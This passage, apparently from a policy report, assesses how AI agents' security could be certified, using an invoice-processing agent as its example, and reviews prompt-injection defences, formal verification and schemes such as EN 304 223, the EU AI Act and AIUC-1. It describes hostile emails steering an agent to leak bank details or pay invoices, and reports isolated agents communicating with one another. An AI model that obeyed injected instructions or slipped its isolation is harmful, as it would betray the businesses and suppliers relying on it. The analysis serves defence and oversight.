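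An attacker who learns one bit per run needs many runs to extract some secrets. A British bank account has a six-digit sort code and an eight-digit account number, so identifying the right one of 10^14 possible combinations takes up to 47 yes-or-no answers. If each hostile email revealed one bit, the attacker would need about 47 emails for each supplier, whereas an agent without CaMeL might disclose every supplier's details in reply to one email. A certifier might be able to state a maximum rate of leakage, but could not promise that nothing leaks.

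### CaMeL's successors

Companies cannot easily add CaMeL to an existing agent because they would have to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's interpreter. Progent and FORGE work with unmodified agents. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions, and the Progent paper reports that this cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. But Progent uses a language model to write the permissions. A certifier would want people to review and fix them first, because otherwise the certificate would again depend on a model's judgement.

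Research in 2026 has focused on defining the guarantees more exactly and on leaks. In November, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) presented a design in which a trusted planner fixes the permitted tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted content. A monitor then allows or denies every call, including each request to read more untrusted content. The paper states its definitions of security in a form that a computer can check, which would let a certifier and a vendor agree in advance on what the vendor has to prove. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that applies information-flow control to leaks of private data, the invoice company's main worry.

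Garby contributes a small formal language for describing agents and how information moves through them. Garby considers CaMeL's fixed division between two models too rigid, and observes that designers often relax a system's guarantee on purpose to keep it usable. A certifier should concentrate on those exceptions. At the invoice company, for example, one exception might let the agent quote a supplier's prices back to that supplier, and the certifier would need to know how the agent verifies that the supplier sent the email.

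All these systems also depend on correct labels. If a clerk pastes text from a supplier's email into the agent's instructions, the agent will treat anything an attacker wrote in that text as the company's own words. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, treats unlabeled data as trusted. An evaluator can check for such a dangerous default in minutes, but confirming that every data source has the right label could take weeks.

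### Machine-checked proofs of ordinary software

Containment also fails if an attacker can exploit a bug in the containment software. Testing cannot rule out every bug, but a mathematical proof can rule out a specified kind of bug for every permitted input. Until recently, a proof for a substantial program took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a software verification company, in which the model Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

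The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Claude turned each test into a precise claim that the compiled program would finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof of each claim, and a separate program called Rocq checked every step. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library.

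The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Nobody has to read them, because Rocq checks them. Claude also found and fixed bugs that years of testing had missed. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which a fuzz test would rarely try.

A proof covers only the properties that somebody has written down. The 239 proofs show that the programs do not crash, not that they give the right answers. Keles (2026) therefore argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified". Suppose the invoice company had a proof that its payment software never approves more than 20,000 a day. If the specification did not mention the currency, the proof would be correct, but an attacker could still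 submit invoices in a currency worth more than the pound.

The proofs also assume a particular environment. Anthropic and Theorem modelled single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of the Linux operating system. If that description is wrong, a program could crash despite its proof. Most business servers also use other kinds of processor.

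Bugs can also occur in code that a proof doesn't cover. A post on kirancodes.me describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library with a proof that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte restores the original. The tester had Claude run more than 105 million fuzz tests. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that these found no memory errors in the library's own code, but found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. This is good evidence that the proofs worked, but also a reason for certifiers to ask what each proof assumes.

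*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from the verification firm Runtime Verification, argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove. A certifier could leave the proof to the proof checker and have people examine the specification and its assumptions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. For the payment software, the main specification might be one sentence about the total amount, the currency and the period.

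### What containment costs in usefulness

Critics can object that containment removes much of an agent's value. The invoice agent's cap applies to genuine invoices as well as false ones, so doubling the cap to get more work out of the agent also doubles the worst-case loss. But the company can reduce that loss without reducing the number of invoices the agent can pay. For example, reconciling every day would halve the loss to £20,000, though it would take staff time.

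Information-flow control is more restrictive, especially when an agent has to read untrusted content before it can decide what to do. An agent told to "deal with" a supplier's email cannot make a complete plan without knowing what the supplier is asking for. CaMeL can refer the decision to a person, which brings back approval fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field. They also cite AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, which found that CaMeL and similar defences can be too restrictive in realistic work. The drop from 84% to 77% on AgentDojo may therefore understate the loss for a general assistant.

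Some designs accept weaker protection to keep the agent more useful. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes one that lets agents work with untrusted data but blocks particular dangerous actions. The invoice agent needs little of this flexibility, because its program can stay almost unchanged from one email to the next. The loss of usefulness is a much more serious problem for a personal assistant with access to its owner's whole mailbox.

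### When certified parts make an insecure whole

Suppose one certifier approves an email tool because it cannot read financial records, and another approves a finance tool because it cannot send anything outside the company. Both certificates are correct, but an agent that has both tools can read suppliers' prices with the finance tool and email them to a criminal.

Conventional software has the same composition problem. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a study in which Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 large open-source projects. Claude found 162 combinations of settings that the software accepted even though its documentation did not explain how they should behave together. Some disabled security controls. In one project, an administrator could require users to prove their identity with a certificate, but another setting silently cancelled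 that requirement, and the conflict went unnoticed for 21 years.

Certifiers cannot test every combination of settings. Twenty on/off settings allow more than a million combinations, and the 25 projects had over 3,800 security-related options. A certifier can instead fix one configuration, evaluate the whole system in it, and certify only that configuration. Certificates for the parts would save some work, but the certifier would still have to trace how data and permissions pass between them. CaMeL's labels help with this tracing because they stay attached to a price when it moves from the finance tool to the email tool.

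Srivastava adds two rules for agents that work together. An agent that delegates a task should not be able to pass on permissions it does not have. A certifier should also account for the possibility that controls fail together. If one control fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both could fail at once up to 10% of the time.

### When isolation fails

In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had been communicating with one another. A certifier therefore has to test isolation rather than rely on a diagram of how it should work. Even a good test may miss a flaw, so the worst-case loss should not depend on a single barrier.

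The invoice company could add a second barrier at its bank. It could pay invoices from a separate account that holds £40,000 and has no overdraft, and have a member of staff top it up only after a reconciliation. If the agent escaped from its machine and took over the payment software, it could spend only what was in that account, provided it could not reach the company's other accounts. This also solves the problem of three daily allowances falling between reconciliations, because the balance limits the total loss even when the allowance resets.

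Confidential data has no equivalent of a limited balance. The company can reduce the number of records at risk by storing fewer where the agent might reach them, but the certifier would still have no basis for stating a maximum loss in pounds if those records leaked.

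## Standards and laws that certify security controls

A certificate of containment would have to describe one agent in one company, including its payment caps and bank accounts. The certificates that vendors could show the invoice company in 2026 were mostly more general. They certify that an organisation has put a list of security measures in place, which assessors confirm mainly from documents, settings and interviews. How much the company can learn from such a certificate about hostile emails depends on which measures the list requires and how closely the assessors checked them.

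| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | An independent certifier | Records, interviews and samples of work |
| HITRUST's AI security certification | The security of AI systems an organisation deploys | An outside assessor, then HITRUST | Policies, settings and records |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | An AI provider's controls | The provider itself | Answers to a questionnaire |
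| CMMC, Level 2 | Systems on which US defence contractors handle sensitive information | An outside assessor or the contractor, depending on the contract | Documents, interviews and tests of controls |
| Singapore's Cyber Trust mark | An organisation's cybersecurity as a whole | An independent certifier | A risk assessment and proof of matching measures |

None of these schemes sets a maximum attack success rate.

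### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation develops or uses AI. The certifier first reviews the organisation's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between.

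The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the older and much more common standard for information security. Under both, the vendor decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there and chooses controls. It then compares its choices with a reference list in the standard and explains any omissions. The list in ISO/IEC 27001 has 93 controls, including access rights, backups and network security. The 38 in ISO/IEC 42001 deal more with matters such as data quality, effects on people and who is responsible for the AI. A vendor certified only under ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore have had its defences against conventional intrusion examined less closely than a vendor certified only under ISO/IEC 27001.

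Both standards let the vendor set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose the invoice agent's vendor finds that 3% of hostile emails succeed, records the risk and has its managers accept it. A certifier might find nothing wrong, because the vendor followed the procedure. But if the agent leaks data, the vendor may lose a customer, while the invoice company has to answer to all its suppliers. The company might have refused the same risk, but it can't tell from the certificate that the vendor accepted it.

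### What EN 304 223 requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, deals with attacks on AI much more directly. ETSI is a European standards body, and it built the standard partly on a UK government code of practice. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. Its 13 principles follow an AI system through five phases:

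| Phase | Principles | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: staff awareness, secure design, risk management, human responsibility | The agent gets only the permissions it needs |
| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | The vendor tests the agent before release |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | Clerks learn how the agent can fail |
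| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | The company logs what the agent does |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal | The company deletes the agent's data and settings when it retires the agent |

Under the standard, the vendor is a "Developer" and the invoice company is a "System Operator", because it deploys the agent in its own business. The company therefore has its own duties to test the agent, with the vendor's support, before using it and to prepare a plan for recovering from an attack.

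ETSI's documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. They require developers and operators to ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks, and to test those systems. They only recommend that developers and operators use independent security testers, so a vendor whose own staff did all the testing could still conform. They also recommend, but do not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version that needs new tests.

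The requirement to withstand attacks does not specify how strong an attacker the system must resist or how often an attack may succeed. Assessors might therefore disagree on whether to pass an invoice agent that stops 97% of hostile emails.

The standard acknowledges that developers are likely to discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to document where the data came from. If somebody later identifies a poisoned web page, these records could show whether a model was trained on it. They would not help a buyer find a backdoor that nobody has reported.

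ETSI's closest provision to a certificate of limits requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers cannot resolve, and requires operators to tell users. ETSI recommends that the warning describe the risks, their possible impact and what to do about them. It also acknowledges that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk despite their controls. An assessor could therefore check whether the invoice agent's vendor has warned its customers about prompt injection, and the company would learn from the warning which risk it has to contain itself. The duty is weak because it covers only threats the developer has identified, so a vendor that has not looked hard for threats has little to disclose.

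Assessors also need an agreed way to decide whether a system conforms. ETSI left this to a separate specification, TS 104 216, which was still in development when wired-gov, a site that carries UK government announcements, covered the new standard in January 2026. ETSI also announced a companion report on generative AI, but that report mainly covers deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright.

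### HITRUST and STAR for AI

HITRUST is an American certification company that started in healthcare. Organisations that deploy AI systems can add its AI security certification, which has up to 44 requirements, to one of its general security assessments. An outside assessor examines the evidence, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing a certificate. This review makes it harder for an organisation to benefit from choosing a lenient assessor.

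According to HITRUST's guidance, the certification does not cover risks that arise when an organisation's staff simply use AI in their work, which call for measures such as training and rules on acceptable use. If the invoice agent's vendor held the certificate, the assessment would not have covered whether the invoice company's clerks paste suppliers' emails into the agent's instructions. The certification also leaves out AI ethics, privacy and safety, and HITRUST describes it as a complement to the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. HITRUST calls it "not exhaustive" and advises organisations to go beyond it where their use of AI requires.

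HITRUST does not state how capable an attacker a certified system should resist, though a reader could easily conclude that the certificate settles the security question, because most of these exclusions concern other subjects. It requires security evaluations such as red teaming, and an assessor can confirm that the vendor carried one out. The invoice company would still need the red team's report to learn whether the testers spent a month adapting their attacks or an afternoon running a standard collection.

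The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, launched STAR for AI in October 2025. It uses a catalogue of 243 control objectives in 18 areas, some of them specific to AI. At Level 1, the provider answers a questionnaire about these controls and posts the answers in a public registry. Level 2 adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a review in which an AI tool scores the quality of the answers.

In conformity assessment terms, Level 1 is a first-party statement. A buyer can read the provider's answers, which most certificates do not allow, and can hold the provider to them in a contract. At Level 2 the buyer also knows that an independent certifier has examined how the provider manages AI. But a high score for a clear and complete answer about prompt injection does not measure how well the provider's controls work.

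### How the EU AI Act treats certificates

In the EU, a certificate could have legal force. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It names data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, model evasion, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws, but not prompt injection.

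Under Article 42 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Authorities treat the system as compliant unless they have reason to think otherwise. The presumption applies only "in so far as" the certificate covers those requirements. For example, a certificate for the payment software around a model would create no presumption that the model is protected against data poisoning.

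High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Approving invoices is not on the list, so the invoice agent probably falls outside Article 15, though its vendor could choose to meet the same requirements. For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems and declare that they comply. Third-party assessment is mainly limited to some biometric systems and to products that already need it, such as many medical devices.

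The presumption in Article 42 is also of little practical use so far, because no EU cybersecurity scheme has requirements written for AI. ENISA's *Exploring the Feasibility of EU Cybersecurity Certification in support of New Technologies* (2023) mentions working groups on three candidate schemes, for IT products, cloud services and 5G networks. By January 2026 the EU had adopted only the scheme for IT products, the EUCC, which uses the Common Criteria. A vendor might get an EUCC certificate for a product that contains AI, but the evaluators would have no agreed EU requirements to assess the model against.

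### What ENISA's feasibility work found

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has studied how certification could cover AI. *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2024) gives the example of a private clinic that rents a cloud platform, trains a model on it to detect osteoporosis from X-rays, and sells the tool to other clinics. The tool may count as a medical device, which would need third-party assessment, while the platform in principle falls outside the AI Act.

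Pascu identifies the cloud scheme as the certification option for this case, but the EU had not adopted it. Pascu also lists retraining, overlapping laws and the supply chain as challenges. The supply chain is a challenge for the invoice company too, because one firm trained the model, another built the agent, and the company itself connected the agent to its payments. A certificate for any one of them would not cover decisions made by the other two.

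A year later, Pascu (2025), in *AI and cybersecurity*, presented preliminary findings on what certification would need before it could cover AI:

- AI-specific controls, as extensions to the EUCC and the draft cloud scheme
- products designed so that certificates for different parts can be combined
- organisational standards that cover threats to AI
- evaluation standards written for AI and machine learning
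- guidance on assessing the risks of particular AI systems

Pascu called the results encouraging but stressed that the work was a feasibility study, not a complete scheme. The largest obstacle is probably the lack of evaluation standards. Certifiers could take a list of controls from ETSI, but they would still need an agreed way to decide whether a control works well enough.

*On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, June 2025), a paper by advisers to ENISA, urges the agency to establish evaluation methods, baselines and metrics for the security of AI systems. It also recommends standard contract clauses that buyers could use to verify a vendor's compliance. The paper is not ENISA's official position.

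The EU's more recent plans do not fill the gap. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, the European Commission promises to support a European centre of expertise that would evaluate AI models from 2027. The centre will help developers comply with the AI Act, but it "will not be a conformity assessment body". It will focus mainly on systemic risks, such as whether a model could help criminals carry out cyberattacks, and on how well developers limit those risks. None of the plan's first nine key actions creates a certification scheme for AI.

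### The draft European standard, prEN 18282

Providers will have another route to a presumption of compliance if the EU approves a suitable standard. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282) is meant to support Article 15. It reached the formal comment stage in May 2026, more than eight months late, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. Conforming to it would give providers no legal benefit until the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

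The draft requires a provider to identify its system's vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks, and then to select measures. For each kind of attack named in Article 15, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. These measures take up about eleven pages, while threats to generative AI, including language models, take up less than two, although the draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection.

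The draft goes further than EN 304 223 on testing. It has separate clauses on red teaming, on resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks and leaks of confidential data, and on what testers assume the attacker knows. It also aims to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the clause on acceptance criteria covers every kind of high-risk AI, from medical imaging to recruitment, in less than a page. That leaves little room for numerical thresholds, so providers will probably have to set most of them.

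The CEN-CENELEC draft states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that its measures do not guarantee protection against all attacks. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense while defences are immature, but two systems could conform to the standard with very different levels of protection, and a buyer would have to read the documentation to find the difference.

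### The Cybersecurity Act 2 and the delay to December 2027

In January, the European Commission proposed revising the law behind the EU's certification schemes. *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) describes the implementation of the certification framework as "stalled" and sets out procedures for producing schemes faster. Certification would remain voluntary. The proposal also allows for a new kind of scheme that would certify an organisation's overall "cyber posture", so that it could show compliance with several laws at once.

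Such a scheme could save companies a lot of paperwork, but it would certify the organisation rather than its AI. The invoice company would learn that its vendor protects its own networks, which it can already learn from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. ENISA would still have to draft a scheme for AI products after the law passes.

The law was not close to passing by the end of 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026) in May, member states generally welcomed the changes to certification but wanted a larger role in the process and questioned some of the deadlines. Governments were still changing the text in early December, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (2026). They had just dropped a power to designate whole countries as cyber risks, which concerned suppliers rather than certification.

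The EU has postponed the duties that would create demand for certificates. The Society for Computers & Law reports in *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* that the AI part of a package to simplify digital laws became final on 29 June 2026. This part moved the start of most duties for high-risk AI, including Article 15, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

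The delay gives standards bodies time to finish. If prEN 18282 appears on schedule, providers of most high-risk systems will have almost eleven months to apply it before their duties begin. For now, a vendor that claims its system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements is referring to rules that do not yet bind it and a standard that is still a draft. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An older product bought in 2028 may therefore never have had to meet Article 15.

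Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may matter more to the invoice company. It applies in full from 11 December 2027 and covers most software products sold in the EU, whether or not they are high-risk AI. The Act bars manufacturers from supplying products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. It is unclear how this rule will apply to prompt injection, because vendors know their models are vulnerable to it and cannot fully fix them. A strict reading could keep many AI agents off the market, while a loose one would give buyers little more protection than they have now.

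### The United States and Singapore

The US has no national certificate for the security of AI systems. NIST writes guidance that other bodies can turn into requirements. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The profile helps organisations set priorities but has no pass-or-fail criteria.

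NIST's control overlays could become more useful to certifiers. An overlay adapts NIST's large catalogue of security controls to a particular technology or use. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The single-agent overlay would apply to the invoice agent. If an overlay required permission limits outside the model, for example, an assessor could check them as easily as any other setting.

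The US has a large certification programme for defence contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). At Level 2, a contractor must meet 110 requirements for protecting sensitive government information. Assessors check 320 specific points across these requirements by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing controls. An AI agent that handles such information is subject to the same requirements as other software, but none of the 110 addresses prompt injection or data poisoning.

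CMMC also turns its list of controls into a score. Each requirement is worth one, three or five points. A contractor with 88 out of 110 points can get a conditional certificate if it has met the most important requirements, and then has 180 days to fix the rest. This is a reasonable way to get thousands of companies to improve, but an attacker needs only one gap, and a contractor can pass with several. In December 2025 Congress directed the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, building on existing programmes such as CMMC, so AI-specific requirements may follow.

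In April 2025 Singapore's Cyber Security Agency extended the Cyber Trust mark, a national certificate for organisations, to cover the security of AI, cloud services and industrial equipment. The mark has five tiers, and the top one covers 22 areas of cybersecurity. An organisation assesses its risks to find the tier that suits it, and an independent certifier checks whether its measures match that tier.

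The Cyber Trust mark is the only certificate described here that is designed mainly for organisations like the invoice company rather than for its vendor. A certifier would look at how the company chose the agent, who can change its settings and what happens after an incident, because the vendor cannot make these decisions for its customers. But the higher tiers recognise a more thorough security programme, and a company could reach one while using a model that most hostile emails can manipulate.

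### The case for certifying controls

Checking controls takes much less work than attacking a system well. An assessor can confirm in an afternoon that the invoice agent keeps logs, that former employees can no longer log in, and that the agent's password doesn't give access to payroll. Different assessors should also reach the same answer, whereas their estimates of how much effort an attack would take can differ.

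Control audits can also use statistics that do not work for adaptive attackers. Suppose the vendor requires a second engineer to approve every change to the agent's instructions. An auditor picks 25 of the past year's changes at random and finds that all 25 had approval. The formula for test attacks that all fail then gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 11% of the year's changes lacked approval. This bound is valid because the auditor samples from changes that have already happened, although a vendor could still falsify its records.

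Many of the failures these checks find are dangerous however the model behaves. For example, an intruder who steals the agent's password does not need prompt injection. The European Commission argues in its action plan that basic security matters more as AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and it urges organisations to install patches sooner. An auditor can measure how long a vendor takes to install them.

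Lists of controls especially help small organisations. Beltrán Pardo and colleagues point out that small and medium-sized firms often have no risk management policy, and recommend giving them a simple worksheet for adopting AI. A firm that has never considered what its agent can access may gain more from doing so than from knowing a precise attack success rate.

The strength of the evidence depends on the type of control. Confirming that a payment cap is in force is nearly the same as confirming that it works, but the effect of an email filter depends on the emails that attackers send. Control-based certification therefore suits containment much better than it suits defences inside or around the model.

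### The case against

The main objection is that an assessor can correctly record that a control exists even if it does almost nothing to stop a capable attacker. A vendor using any of the twelve defences tested by Nasr and colleagues could have shown an auditor the software, its settings and the inventors' own test results. Adaptive attackers could break all twelve, but an auditor following a checklist would have had no reason to find this out.

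Supporters of the standards can reply that ETSI, CEN-CENELEC and HITRUST all acknowledge that risk remains or that their requirements are incomplete. But few buyers read the documents that contain these warnings, and a vendor's website usually shows only a logo. A manager at the invoice company who sees "AI security certified" would need unusual expertise to ask which attacks the certifier considered.

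Another objection is that AI systems change between audits. In January 2026, ETSI announced a specification for continuous checks and argued that audits at a single point in time are "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that are updated and retrained (ETSI, 2026). ETSI was promoting its own product, but a vendor may indeed replace the model behind its agent several times during the three years of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Continuous checks would catch changed settings sooner, but they would not catch new attacks.

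Standards bodies could answer part of the first objection by writing requirements about outcomes. EN 304 223 already requires systems to withstand attacks, and a later edition could specify the attacker's time, knowledge and tools, along with the highest acceptable success rate. Assessors would then have to attack the system themselves or supervise someone else's attack, which would cost more and give less repeatable results.

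A cheaper improvement would be to publish the unresolved threats that EN 304 223 already requires developers to disclose. If a certifier attached that list to the certificate and confirmed that it included every threat the vendor's own testers had reported, a company planning to use the vendor's agent to handle invoices would at least learn that the vendor could not stop prompt injection. The company could then remove the agent's access to suppliers' bank details before switching it on.

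## Schemes that test how AI systems behave

A certifier could send the invoice agent hostile emails and count how many succeed, instead of checking that it has an email filter. Several schemes in 2026 rely on testing the AI system itself, although most test for ordinary errors. AIUC-1, a private certification for AI agents, tests most directly for attacks.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched the AIUC-1 certification scheme in 2025. In July 2026, AIUC included the requirements then in force in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, by Limebear, counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them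 mandatory. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company certified under AIUC-1.

Many of the requirements resemble those of the schemes that certify controls. The vendor must keep logs, for example, and write a plan for security breaches. But six requirements call for outside testing at least once a quarter. Three of these matter most to the invoice company:

| Requirement | What the testers try | Example for the invoice agent |
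|---|---|---|
| B001, adversarial robustness | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and simulated malicious use of tools | An email tells the agent to reveal a supplier's bank details |
| D004, tool calls | Unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions outside the agent's job | The agent tries to approve an invoice for £5,001 |
| C012, customer-defined risk | Other harmful outputs on the vendor's own list of risks | The agent quotes one supplier's prices to another |

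The other three cover offensive or otherwise harmful outputs, off-topic answers and made-up facts.

AIUC-1 also covers containment. Requirement D003 calls for limits on which tools an agent can use, along with "rate limits and transaction caps", while human approval of sensitive actions is optional. Requirement A003 limits the agent's access to data, for instance to what it needs for its task, so an auditor could ask why the invoice agent can read bank details. AIUC-1 does not specify how low a cap should be, so daily caps of £20,000 and £2 million could both meet D003.

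### Whether there is a pass mark

None of these requirements sets a maximum attack success rate. Under B001, the vendor must record its test results, then assign someone to fix each weakness by a deadline based on the weakness's severity. The vendor grades severity according to its own risk tolerance, which may be higher than its customers'.

AIUC gives the example of an agent that might make an unauthorised refund. Testers try to get it to misuse its tools, and the report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, any fixes and retests, and the remaining risk. The institution using the agent then decides whether that risk is acceptable. This is a sensible division of work, but the acceptance criteria appear in each report rather than in the standard.

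According to Limebear, the tests produce pass and fail rates for each category of risk, and a vendor receives the certificate "upon passing". AIUC may apply a threshold that it does not publish. Without a published threshold, a buyer cannot tell from the certificate whether 0.1% or 3% of hostile emails succeeded.

### How AIUC tests and certifies an agent

Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the process from the point of view of Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor. It usually takes four to eight weeks:

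1. AIUC and the vendor look for gaps in the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards.
2. AIUC helps the vendor close the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent in production with simulated attacks and other scenarios.
4. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Sensiba, an accounting and advisory firm, reports that auditors must examine the agent's production code, configuration and logs. Sensiba has provisional accreditation and must complete an audit under observation to receive full accreditation. BSI, the UK's national standards body and a large commercial certifier, also audits for AIUC-1. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

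AIUC accredits these auditors itself. By contrast, a certifier of AI management systems can seek accreditation from a national body such as UKAS, which does not write the standard or sell the certificate. Zeltser adds in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses both its auditor and the agent to be certified. A vendor could submit a cautious agent with few tools and sell the invoice company a more powerful one.

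The number of tests is also a poor guide to how hard the testers tried. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) points out that the advertised figure of more than 5,000 scenarios includes many versions of the same kinds of attack. Mindgard sells attack testing, so it benefits when vendors do more of it, but the point is sound. The totals also vary. UiPath, an automation company, reported more than 2,000 scenarios for a whole suite of products.

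### How often the tests and requirements change

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months. The auditor returns once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests and updates the standard every quarter. The January 2026 update changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard.

This is much faster than the three-year cycle of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but a vendor can still replace the model the day after a test. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to decide which changes need formal approval, and suggests including a new model, a material change to the agent's instructions, or a change of about 10% in the agent's test results. The vendor must test such changes before release, but can run the tests itself. Under this wording, the invoice company could use a new model for almost three months before an outsider tested it.

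AIUC recommended a stricter rule to the Financial Stability Board, under which financial institutions would reassess an agent after any material change, including changes to its tools, permissions, data sources or the threats it faces. If the certificate worked the same way, giving the invoice agent access to contracts would lead to a new test of what a hostile email could extract from them.

It is also unclear what happens when a certified agent fails a quarterly test. Mindgard found no published procedure or grace period. A buyer could ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to report a failed test, since the badge might otherwise stay on the vendor's website while the vendor works on a fix.

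### The ElevenLabs certificate and policy

ElevenLabs holds the best-known AIUC-1 certificate. Its customers use its software to build voice agents for support, sales and scheduling. On 11 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it had obtained the certificate and, with it, insurance for the agents. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers the actions of agents that customers deploy.

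The agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. ElevenLabs describes the tests as "confirming their robustness" but gives no failure rate, either overall or for prompt injection. Even if every attack in a category of average size had failed, which ElevenLabs did not claim, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.7%, and it would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

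A customer's own agent does not automatically share the platform's certificate. ElevenLabs estimates that agents built on its platform start "up to 75%" of the way to certification. Limebear gives the example of Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, which certified its enquiry agent in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. That makes certification practical for smaller firms. But the percentage is a share of the requirements, not of the risk, and the danger may come from what the customer adds to the platform. Even if the invoice company had built its agent on a certified platform, it would still have connected the agent to its own payments and supplier records.

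### How certification leads to insurance

Insurers normally base premiums on past losses. In an episode of the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, AIUC's representatives argue that loss data becomes obsolete for AI because the models change so quickly. Test results can partly replace it by giving the insurer an estimate of how often an agent fails now.

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on certification. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money.

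The strength of that reason depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC arranges policies on behalf of a licensed insurer and is not one itself, with Beazley named as a partner. In that case, the insurer would pay the claims and AIUC would earn commission, part of which may depend on low losses. AIUC would lose some income if it certified bad agents, but much less than a company that had to pay for the damage.

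The insurer has a strong reason to want accurate test results, but it can profit from insuring an agent that often fails if the premium is high enough and the policy limits the payout. A policy is therefore weak evidence that losses would stay within the invoice company's tolerance. The company would need to know who receives the money after an incident, what the maximum payout is and whether the policy covers a leak of supplier data. The ElevenLabs announcement gives no details on these points and does not name the insurers.

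### What AIUC-1 makes public

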